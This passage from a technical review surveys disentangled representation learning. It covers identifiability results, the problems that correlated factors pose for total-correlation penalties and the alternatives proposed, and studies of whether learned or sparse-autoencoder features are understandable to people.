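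Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five sources and 40 sessions. Its features had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources, even though the beta-TCVAE penalises total correlation directly.

*I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee requires unlimited data, a fully flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the features for each image, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues have also withdrawn their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof. The theorem also supports a different kind of independence from the one that TC penalties enforce. If u is the class label y, the theorem requires the factors to be independent within each class, TC(z|y)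 = 0, but allows them to be dependent across the whole data set.

### Recovery from pairs of images

Neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. A robot arm may bend one joint while the rest of the scene stays still. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of such frames in place of labels. It assumes that the factors are independent, and that the second image shares some factor values with the first and has newly drawn values for the others.

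Suppose two images share position p = 1, but the colour changes from c = 0 to c = 1. Only one true factor changes, but both turned features change, from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0). A model that has to represent the pair with one changed feature and one unchanged feature therefore cannot use the turned axes.

The theorem requires the number of changed factors to be known and the same for every pair, but it doesn't require knowing which factors changed. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If the factors are continuous and the generator is smooth and invertible, any model that matches the distribution of the pairs recovers each factor, though the factors may be in a different order and each may be changed by a one-to-one transformation.

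The practical method does not need to know how many factors the two images share. For each feature, it measures the distance between the encoder's distributions for the two images. It treats a feature as shared if this distance is less than halfway between the smallest and the largest, and averages the shared features' encodings across the pair. It then trains the model as a beta-VAE. The halfway rule is not guaranteed to work in general, but in a study of more than 15,000 models on five data sets, Locatello and colleagues found that this training reliably learned disentangled features, and that they could select good models without knowing the factors. The gain over the earlier study of single images came from information about what had stayed the same between the two images, not from enforcing independence more strongly.

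### Recovery from class labels

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary classifier training can also recover factors. They assume that the factors of each image form a point z on a sphere. They also assume that the points of class c cluster around a central vector v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so a larger κ means tighter clusters.

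If the classes are equally common, the true probability of class c for an image is also proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A classifier with features f(x) and class weights w_c assigns it a probability proportional to exp(β w_c·f(x)), where β is a learned scale. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree, so for any two classes a and c,

β (w_c − w_a)·f(x) = κ (v_c − v_a)·z.

If enough classes point in different directions, these equations make f(x) a linear function of z. The argument does not require independent features. It recovers less than the previous two results, because a linear function can still mix every factor into every feature.

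In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the features explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. The figure fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% with five factors in much tighter clusters. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks on standard disentanglement data sets to predict only the object's category. On 3D Shapes, linear predictions of object size from a convolutional network's features correlated at 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from raw pixels. On dSprites, the correlation for horizontal position was also 0.99, but raw pixels gave 0.92.

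The theorem cannot explain the dSprites result. It applies only when every direction of z affects the true class probabilities, and position in dSprites has no effect on them because it is independent of shape. Position is a nuisance for this task, and a classifier that compressed its input as far as possible would have discarded it. Yet position remained easy to predict, which counts against the view that ordinary training makes features invariant. It is also unclear how much the class labels contributed, since the comparison on these data sets was with raw pixels rather than an untrained network.

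High accuracy does not guarantee that a network has recovered the true factors. In one simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues designed the data so that one observed variable was enough to tell the recording sessions apart. A network trained to predict the session then reached high accuracy without separating the true factors. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem relies on exact class probabilities, but a network can get most labels right without them.

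### Independence in how factors act

Matthes and colleagues make assumptions about the generator instead of assuming that the factors are statistically independent. They call their condition mechanistic independence, and its strictest version requires different factors to change different pixels. Consider a picture of two lamps in which each factor sets the brightness of one lamp. If the two brightnesses are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the total correlation at zero. But each rotated feature changes the pixels of both lamps, which violates the condition.

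Formally, for any two factors, the product of a pixel's derivatives with respect to each factor must be zero at every pixel of every image. A factor may consist of several numbers, such as all the properties of one object, as long as it cannot be split into parts that affect separate pixels. If the true factors meet these conditions and the learned decoder also makes each learned feature affect separate pixels, then near any image each learned feature matches one true factor, up to order and an invertible transformation. The match extends to the whole data set if, roughly, the possible factor values form a connected region without holes.

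The theorem assumes little about the distribution of the factors. Every region of possible values must have some probability, but within that limit the factors can be arbitrarily dependent. If the two lamps usually brighten together, the theorem still identifies the individual lamps, whereas a penalty on total correlation would push the features away from them.

This requires a strong assumption about images. Separate objects that never overlap satisfy it, but the size and colour of a single object do not, because both change the same pixels. A weaker version lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, as long as each also affects some that the other does not, which allows for shadows, reflections and partial occlusion. It also requires the learned decoder to have no more links between features and pixels than the true generator has, and adds a further condition on which pixels each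 feature affects. Even this version excludes simple cases, such as the position and colour of a plain shape on a black background. A small shift changes only the pixels along the shape's edge, and recolouring the shape changes all of those too.

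## The objection that real factors are correlated

If the true factors are independent, their total correlation (TC) is zero, but so is the TC of many mixtures of them. If the factors are correlated, some mixtures have a lower TC than the factors themselves, so penalizing TC pushes training away from the true factors.

### Height and foot length

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with people's height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, even though we can imagine one measurement changing without the other. Suppose the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Their total correlation is then −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats.

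Now take their scaled sum and difference:

s = (h + f)/√2 and d = (h − f)/√2.

The variable s has variance 1.8 and d has variance 0.2. Their covariance is zero because h and f have equal variances, and since everything is Gaussian, s and d are independent. Roughly, s is a person's overall size and d is how tall they are for their foot size. Both pairs allow equally good reconstructions, but with γ = 40, FactorVAE would add a penalty of about 20 nats for h and f and none for s and d.

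Rescaling each feature, or applying any other one-to-one function to it, leaves TC unchanged. Any two features that correspond one-to-one with h and f respectively therefore also have a TC of 0.51 nats, so features with a TC of zero cannot be disentangled in this example.

Ordinary VAEs have a similar problem because their prior treats the features as independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that such a model can match the true distribution of images only if its features are entangled. A disentangled model would generate too many tall people with small feet. The proof also implies that if each image determines its factors, the disentangled model's average log-likelihood is below the optimum by at least the factors' TC, which is 0.51 nats here.

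### What trained models learn

The experiments of Träuble and colleagues, published in 2021, included 2,880 models trained without labels. They used six VAE objectives on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm) in which two factors were correlated. They drew the values of those factors from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² ),

where α adjusts for the factors' different ranges. The parameter σ sets how far the values stray from a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, the strongest setting, σ = 0.2, gives a correlation of about 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the example. Settings of 0.4 and 0.7 give about 0.40 and 0.16.

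Each pair of factors has an entanglement score, which is higher when the same features are important for predicting both. The table gives the average score for object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes.

| Objective | Independent factors | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| FactorVAE | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, which put extra weight on TC, separated size and angle better than beta-VAE when the two were independent, but worse when they were strongly correlated. This is what the height example predicts. The effect was smaller on other data. Averaged over all six objectives, the correlated pair's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the robot arm.

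Träuble and colleagues also examined the model with the best overall disentanglement score on the most correlated version of 3D Shapes. One feature, corresponding to s, tracked the direction in which size and angle increase together, and another, corresponding to d, tracked the smaller variation perpendicular to it. The model still encoded both factors and could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had almost no chance of appearing in training.

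A few labels can therefore remove much of the entanglement. In the height example, h = (s + d)/√2 and f = (s − d)/√2, so a linear regression can recover the factors. With 100 labelled images, such a regression lowered the entanglement score on 3D Shapes from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Other pairs of factors scored about 0.08. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

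Linear regression can fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour, or when the two factors are spread over more than two features. For these cases, Träuble and colleagues tried a small neural network with 1,000 labels from uncorrelated data. It lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better, and often gave perfect disentanglement scores even when the factors were still correlated across the pairs. Locatello and colleagues had earlier trained on such pairs with independent factors.

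### Every combination possible, though not equally likely

Several researchers have replaced independence with a weaker requirement. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that every combination of feature values be possible. If S is the support, the set of values with non-zero probability, the condition is

S(z) = S(z₁) × S(z₂) × … × S(z_k).

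Independent features always meet this condition, but strongly correlated features can meet it too. If height h and foot length f both range from −2 to 2 and every combination occurs, however rarely, their possible values fill a square, so they meet the condition. The possible values of s and d fill a diamond, and they do not meet it because the largest s occurs only with d = 0. This difference depends on the limited ranges. If h and f followed an exact Gaussian, which has no limits, s and d would also meet the condition.

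During training, Roth and colleagues estimate how far the features are from meeting the condition, one pair of features at a time. They take every combination of the two features' values in a batch, measure its distance to the nearest combination that actually occurs, and penalise the largest distance. Summed over pairs, the penalty is

Σᵢ<ⱼ max over (a, b) in Zᵢ × Zⱼ of minₙ ‖(a, b) − (zᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, zⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾)‖,

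where Zᵢ is the set of values that feature i takes in the batch and n runs over the images. If a batch has three people with (h, f) equal to (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the missing combination is (−1, 1). Its nearest neighbours are 2 away, so the penalty is 2. Adding a person at (−1, 0.5) lowers it to 0.5.

Strong correlations can still cause problems in practice. If short people with long feet are so rare that most batches contain none, the penalty on h and f is usually as large as if such people did not exist. A factorised support also does not identify the factors on its own, so Roth and colleagues rely on the usual biases of autoencoders to find the right axes.

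Adding the support penalty to beta-VAE also helped tree-based classifiers predict the factors from the features when correlations changed between training and test. Accuracy improved by up to 28%, with the largest gains where the correlations changed most.

### Independence given each factor

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, use labels for the factors. They reserve a group of features for each factor and require the groups to be independent once either factor is known. For height and foot length, the conditions are

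I(z₁; z₂ | h) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | f) = 0.

Let z₁ be a slightly noisy measurement of height and z₂ a slightly noisy measurement of foot length. Among people of the same height, z₁ varies only because of its own noise, which is unrelated to z₂. The same reasoning applies to z₂ among people with the same foot length, so both conditions hold. But s and d fail because, among people of the same height, longer feet raise s and lower d by the same amount.

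Funke and colleagues also prove that full independence loses information. If two discrete factors are dependent, two independent features cannot each determine its own factor. Similarly, in the height example, if one feature is exactly h, an independent second feature can explain at most 36% of the variance in f. If the two features share the loss equally, each can explain 80% of the variance in its own factor.

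The paper also works out the same Gaussian case with noisy measurements. Its text gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match a variance of 0.1. The table shows how much of the factors' variance each model explains when trained at a correlation of 0.8.

| Requirement on the features | Correlation still 0.8 | Correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
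| Independent given each factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The unconstrained model uses the foot measurement to correct errors in the height measurement, and vice versa. This helps slightly while the correlation lasts but hurts once it disappears. By the same formulas, if the correlation reversed to −0.8, the unconstrained model would explain 83.3% of the variance and the conditionally independent one 90.9%.

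Funke and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks by training a discriminator much as FactorVAE does, but they shuffle features only among images with the same label. They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after selecting images so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the rare pictures of unsmiling men, while the new method failed on 25%. The method needs discrete labels, and someone must decide in advance which correlations the model should not use.

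### Correlations hidden within a label

Labels are often coarser than the factors they describe. If a label records only "tall" or "short", foot length still increases with height among the people labelled tall. Requiring independence within that group would remove information about exact height.

*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing each label into modes, which are clusters of similar examples. The label "walking", for instance, may cover both strolling and brisk walking, and some people stroll more than others. Let a₁ be the label, m the mode and a₂ another attribute, such as who is walking. A hidden correlation exists when I(m; a₂ | a₁) > 0. Hu and Chen require I(z₁; z₂ | m) = 0, whereas Funke and colleagues would condition on a₁.

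The modes are unlabelled, so Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, alternates between clustering the features and making them independent within each cluster. Hu and Chen prove that if a cluster mixes modes that correlate with the other attribute, enforcing independence still loses information. Worse features then lead to worse clusters. To prevent this, CoDID learns weights that compensate for the mixing and uses them to decide how to split clusters.

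For the first three columns of the table below, Hu and Chen used test data that reversed the correlations in the training data. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, sporty clothes from chic ones, and working dogs from pets. The class was correlated with colour for the digits and clothes, and with an indoor or outdoor background for the dogs. For the last column, the classifier had to recognise the activities of people who were absent from the training data.

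| Training method | Digits | Clothes | Dogs | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.2% | 77.8% | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Independence | 56.9% | 62.1% | 52.3% | 74.9% |
| Independence given the label | 58.5% | 61.8% | 53.0% | 71.4% |
| Factorised support | 66.5% | 66.2% | 46.8% | 67.1% |
| Independence given the mode (CoDID) | 85.2% | 84.1% | 68.3% | 86.2% |

On the three image tasks, independence, independence given the label and factorised support all gave lower accuracy than training on labels alone. Hu and Chen built these data sets to contain hidden correlations, so the tests favour CoDID. On each of the four natural data sets, all sensor recordings, plain independence did slightly better than training on labels alone. CoDID was the most accurate method on all seven data sets, by an average of about 10 percentage points over training on labels alone.

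### Mixing features from different images

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, work without labels and never measure dependence between features. They encode two images, then build a new set of features by taking some from the first image and the rest from the second:

z_mix = {zⱼ⁽¹⁾ for j in I} ∪ {zⱼ⁽²⁾ for j not in I},

where I is a random selection of features. A decoder turns the mixture into an image. One part of the loss rewards realistic results, as judged by a separately trained image generator. Another checks that encoding the new image gives back the mixed features, which stops the decoder from drawing any realistic picture it likes.

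Combining h from one person with f from another may give an unusual but possible person, while combining s and d from different people can give an impossible one. For example, if heights range from −2 to 2, combining s from a person at (2, 2) with d from a person at (2, −2) gives a height of 4.

Following the protocol of Roth and colleagues, Jung and colleagues tested the method on versions of 3D Shapes with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. They call the setting "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the value of σ, which makes the correlation very strong (about 0.94 for factors with many evenly spaced values). The scores below measure how far each feature helps to predict only one factor, with a maximum of 100. The last row comes from Jung and colleagues and the others from Roth and colleagues.

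| Method | No correlated pairs | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 |
| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 |
| beta-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| beta-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 |
| Mixing features | 83.7 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The support penalty helped beta-VAE in every column, but with three correlated pairs the result was hardly better than beta-TCVAE's. The scores for mixing features barely fell. However, Jung and colleagues used a more powerful decoder and ran only three seeds for each correlated setting. They did not train a TC penalty with the same decoder on the correlated data, so some of the advantage may come from the decoder rather than from dropping independence.

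The objective may also be somewhat affected by correlation. The image generator used to assess realism is trained on the same correlated data, so it assigns a low probability to rare but possible combinations of factors. The steady scores suggest that this mattered little on 3D Shapes.

### Independence after intervention

Defenders of independence can reply that the correlation comes from how the data arose, not from the factors themselves. Träuble and colleagues describe the aim causally, as recovering separate mechanisms that one could change independently. For example, age and sex affect both height and foot length, so height and foot length are correlated in any ordinary sample. They would be independent if an experimenter could set each at random.

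In such an experiment, h and f would have a TC of zero, so a penalty on TC would no longer favour s and d over them.

This justifies describing the factors as independent, but not penalizing dependence in observed data, where h and f still have a TC of 0.51 nats. Weighting rare combinations more heavily could in principle imitate the experiment, but only if the factors are already known. For Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the weights would also have infinite variance, so a few unusual people would dominate the results.

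Factorised support keeps the part of the causal idea that can be detected in observed data. If each factor can be set freely, every combination of values must be possible, even when the factors are correlated in the sample. Roth and colleagues note that Wang and Jordan had independently derived the same requirement from a causal definition of disentanglement.

Träuble and colleagues also trained 1,020 models on pairs of images that imitate interventions. In some, a hidden common cause produced the correlation, so the researchers could change either correlated factor freely. In others, one factor caused the other, so they could freely change only the cause. Disentanglement scores were high in both cases, but they had also been high for pairs that kept the correlation, so intervening seems to have added little. Interventions are easy in rendered scenes, but Träuble and colleagues point out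 that intervening may be impossible for attributes such as a person's sex or race.

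## Whether independent features are features people understand

A feature can match a true factor and still mean nothing to a person. Many researchers hoped that independence would also make features understandable, because a person could then study them one at a time. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) want separate features that each correspond to a human-defined concept, but they define independence and interpretability as different properties.

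In their terms, a feature zᵢ is fully separable when it is independent of the rest. It is fully interpretable with respect to a concept y when

I(zᵢ; y) = H(zᵢ) = H(y),

so that the feature and the concept determine each other. Nobody can check this condition without first choosing a concept. Do and Tran also allow partial interpretability, where the feature determines the concept but contains extra detail. A feature with the values "crimson", "another red" and "not red" is partially interpretable as a feature for red.

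### Concepts that overlap by definition

Human concepts often nest. Suppose 20% of objects are red and 5% are crimson, which is a kind of red. The uncertainty about whether an object is crimson is 0.286 bits. Knowing whether it is red reduces this to 0.162 bits, because doubt remains only for the red objects, a quarter of which are crimson. The two concepts therefore share about 0.12 bits of information. An experimenter could in principle vary correlated physical factors separately, but no experiment can produce a crimson object that isn't red.

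Independent features can still describe these objects. One could keep the feature for red and replace the one for crimson with a feature that is on for the deepest-coloured quarter of both the red objects and the other objects. If crimson means the deepest reds, the two features still determine which objects are crimson. But people have no word for the new feature, and its meaning depends on the data. If 10% of objects were crimson, the new feature would have to cover the deepest-coloured half of each group.

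*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) traces the disagreement about independence to the difference between simple ideas, such as an apple's colour, shape and taste, and the complex ideas built from them. It argues that features should form a similar hierarchy. Independence may suit some simple ideas, but a feature for apples can hardly be independent of the features for their colour and shape.

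### Names and the people who use them

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) includes the person in its definition of interpretability. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which a patient may never have heard of. The same feature can therefore be interpretable to the doctor but not to the patient, although its total correlation (TC) with the other features is the same for both.

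Recovering the true causes of the data may not produce features people understand either. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe, though they easily recognise that it is red. A network that perfectly separated those processes would give most people features they could not name. The gap between the causes and what people recognise can widen as the data get further from everyday experience.

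Marconato and colleagues ask whether a person could transfer a familiar name to a feature. Imagine turning a knob that changes one concept, such as size, and watching the features. Transfer is easy if two conditions hold:

1. Each feature responds to only one concept, which is equivalent to disentanglement.
2. As the concept increases, the feature on average either always rises or always falls.

The second condition matters because a disentangled feature can still represent its factor's values out of order. Suppose a feature represents five sizes, from smallest to largest, by the numbers 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. It depends on size alone, and its TC with the other features is the same as if it had used 1 to 5. It also passes Do and Tran's test, since renumbering the sizes does not change mutual information. But someone who steadily increased the size would see the feature's value rise and fall.

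People may also expect some features to depend on each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so a temperature feature that could rise without affecting the colour feature would puzzle people. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to these cases and to groups of features, such as a distance and an angle that together give a position. They leave it to user studies to establish which combinations people can understand.

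### Rebuilding images with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed such a study in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. A participant sees an image next to a target image from the same model. Each feature has a slider, or a set of buttons if it takes only a few values, and adjusting either one changes the first image immediately. The participant tries to make that image match the target closely enough, and can skip a question after trying for 30 to 45 seconds. People who understand what the controls do should succeed more often and with less trial and error.

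The first experiment checked whether the task could distinguish models that should be easy to understand from ones that should not. It used dSprites and a data set of curves, each a straight line plus a sine wave. For each data set, 15 online participants worked with three models: the true factors, a VAE and a plain autoencoder. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

| Features | dSprites | Curves |
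|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The order matches the models' disentanglement scores. In a small pilot in which participants thought aloud, one worked out all five true factors of dSprites on the first question.

But even true, independent factors can be hard to read. Other participants looked at fixed examples and guessed whether a feature's value was low, medium or high. In one version of this task, they were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder's features of the curves, but only 65% for the true factors. A sine wave's phase was especially confusing, because its lowest and highest values give almost the same curve. Frequency was hard to see when the wave's amplitude was low. Frequency and amplitude are statistically independent, but the visible effect of frequency depends on amplitude. Participants who thought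 aloud said they matched pictures without working out what the features meant, so this task is a poor measure of understanding.

The second experiment used handwritten digits, which have no known list of factors. Each model below had five continuous features, apart from the digit feature described under the table, and was tested with 15 participants.

| Training method | Questions solved | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
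|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| beta-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| beta-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

InfoGAN is an adversarial method that tries to separate the digit from its style without labels, whereas the last model learned from labels to keep the digit in its own feature.

The beta-TCVAE, which penalises TC, did better than the ordinary VAE and the plain autoencoder. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that independence helps people, but it is not strong. The published averages and spreads suggest a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference from the plain autoencoder, well above the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set to allow for running 435 tests.

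The beta-TCVAE also had the highest reconstruction error, which suggests that it generates a narrower range of digits. If so, someone moving the sliders at random would reach the target more often. Ross and colleagues point out that the model with labels had a lower reconstruction error than the beta-TCVAE, and people still did better with it. This supports the advantage of labels more than that of the TC penalty. On the other hand, they excluded people who solved no questions, which may have made the worst models look better than they were.

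The names people gave the features are more revealing. Ten students tried three of the methods while thinking aloud, half using models with five features and half using models with ten. Eight found the beta-TCVAE easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, but nine found it harder than the version with labels. Students called one beta-TCVAE feature "rotate", "diagonal" and "4-5-3", and another "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob". Both features mixed handwriting style with the identity of the digit. In the version with labels, several students independently described the same feature as rotation or skew.

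More features made the task harder. For the model with labels, the students rated their understanding of the features at 3.6 out of 5 on average with five features and 2.4 with ten. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) describes a related trade-off in a model of visual appearance. Larger spaces spread the information over more features and were less interpretable, while smaller ones tended to be less disentangled. Six features gave the best balance.

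Whether people understand a feature also depends on how they view it. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a feature. The researchers trained 120 beta-VAEs and TC-penalised VAEs on each of two data sets and chose one model from each group to study closely. The maps of single features were hard to interpret. One dSprites feature was sensitive to the inside of a square in one image but only to the edges of a square in another. The researchers interpreted the maps themselves rather than testing them with users, and a slider might have made the same feature clearer.

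### Looking for readable directions

A feature can be a single neuron or a direction in the space of neuron activations, which combines several neurons with different weights. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared the two in an early layer of an image classifier. They scored each neuron or direction by how similar its five most activating images were. The score is a rough substitute for human judgement. In an earlier experiment, a version of the same similarity measure predicted people's choices with an AUROC of at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

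Klindt and colleagues found directions by sorting images into clusters with similar activations. These directions scored higher for readability than both single neurons and directions from independent component analysis, which looks for independent features. Clustering may have an advantage here, because it groups similar images by design.

Klindt and colleagues also added pairs of neurons together and checked whether the sum was more interpretable than either neuron alone. Most pairs became less interpretable, but correlated neurons tended to combine better than uncorrelated ones. Some uncorrelated pairs also combined well, so they concluded that interpretability is distinct from decorrelation.

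Interpretability was more closely related to disentanglement. In recordings of 159 neurons from a face-processing area in macaque monkeys, the more interpretable neurons and directions matched individual beta-VAE features more closely. This comparison treats the beta-VAE's features as the true factors of the faces, but nobody knows what the true factors are.

### Sparse dictionaries

Since about 2023, much of the work on interpretable features has used sparsity instead of independence as its criterion. This work is based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works if few concepts are active at once.

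Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the activations measured along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero recovers the strengths of all three concepts exactly. If the first two concepts are active, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active concepts appear at half their true strength.

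Sparse features need not be independent. If exactly one of the three concepts is active at a time and all are equally common, each has an entropy of 0.918 bits and their joint entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so their TC is 1.17 bits. The concepts are dependent because the presence of one rules out the other two.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the activations x of a trained network. Its encoder computes a large number of features, and its decoder adds up their directions dᵢ to rebuild x:

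fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given input. No term penalises dependence between features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production language models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

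Many of the others were recognisable. One was active for references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the dictionary had learned only from text. A feature in the smallest dictionary was active for monuments and popular tourist attractions. A single dictionary can contain both concepts, even though the two features would be dependent because the bridge is a tourist attraction. Sparse dictionaries therefore suit nested concepts more naturally than a set of independent features does.

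Sparsity does not guarantee that people will understand the features either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested sparse features from six vision models and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. After seeing examples of what activated a feature, some participants clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from an ordinary supervised classifier scored 86, while those from four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80.

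Features that responded to small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. Across the six models, this property correlated with the clicking score at 0.91. The models' classification accuracy did not correlate significantly with scores on either task, though six models are too few to rule out a correlation. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so people can think they understand a feature better than they do.

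People also disagree about which features are meaningful. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 participants who passed an attention check judged whether features were semantic, visual, both or neither. When participants disagreed about a visual feature, they most often chose "neither".

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) used a language model in place of most human participants. The model used captions of image patches to guess what a feature represented, then predicted where the feature would be active in other images. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. In a user survey, people's scores on 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

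Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with standard measures of dictionary quality in 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and data set. None of the measures tracked it closely. One measure, coherence, is low when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. Basic sparse autoencoders had coherences between 0.21 and 0.31 and an average interpretability score of 0.26. Another type of autoencoder had coherences above 0.83 but a higher average score, 0.35. More nearly perpendicular directions therefore did not come with more interpretable features, although perpendicular directions are not the same as independent features.

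### Steering one concept at a time

If each feature represents one concept, changing the feature should change only that concept in the network's output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known, then examined several kinds of sparse autoencoder in two ways.

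The first test was correlational and measured how well features predicted the concepts in the input. Most features were informative about only one concept, as disentanglement requires. The main shortcoming was that each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

The second test was causal. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then ran the rest of the network and used a probe on the last layer to measure how all the concepts changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others.

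The intended concept usually became stronger, but others often changed too. When concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data, average selectivity for one common type of autoencoder was 0.29 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma. A score of 0.25 means the unintended changes added up to four times the intended one. A second type scored 0.84 in Pythia and 0.45 in Gemma, and a few features were much more selective than average.

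Each feature caused these side effects on its own by affecting several concepts. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features do not explain the side effects.

A small example shows how all these results can occur together. Let s and t be independent features that perfectly match the sentiment and tense of the input, and suppose a later layer computes its tense score as t + 0.5s. Raising s by 4 then raises the tense score by 2, so changing the sentiment feature also changes the tense. Yet the effects of s and t add, their TC is zero, and each feature still matches its own concept in the input.

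Features can also be causally independent but statistically dependent, like two lamps that usually brighten together although each has its own control. A penalty on TC encourages statistical independence, which concerns how feature values occur together in the data. It does not directly control how the rest of the system responds when someone sets a value by hand, which determines causal independence.

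The study is a limited test of independent features because it did not train features to be independent, covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, and pushed features far outside their normal range. VAEs may also be easier to steer, because a VAE's decoder learns to draw images from its features, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of a network that never learned to use its features. Ross and colleagues tested this kind of control directly with their sliders and found that it varies widely between autoencoders.

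### The defenders' reply

Encouraging independence has led to recognisable features in some cases. On pictures of chairs, the beta-TCVAE learned a feature for the rotation of swivel legs, which the beta-VAE did not. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) matched three learned features of handwritten digits to line thickness, tilt and width. A stronger KL penalty helped, but so did giving the model each digit's label. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines several such methods and reports meaningful features on seven image and tabular data sets.

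These results show that independent features can be understandable. They are weaker evidence that independence makes them so, because the features came from VAEs, whose other biases also favour some directions over others. Researchers also usually identify the meaningful features after training, by looking at what each one changes.

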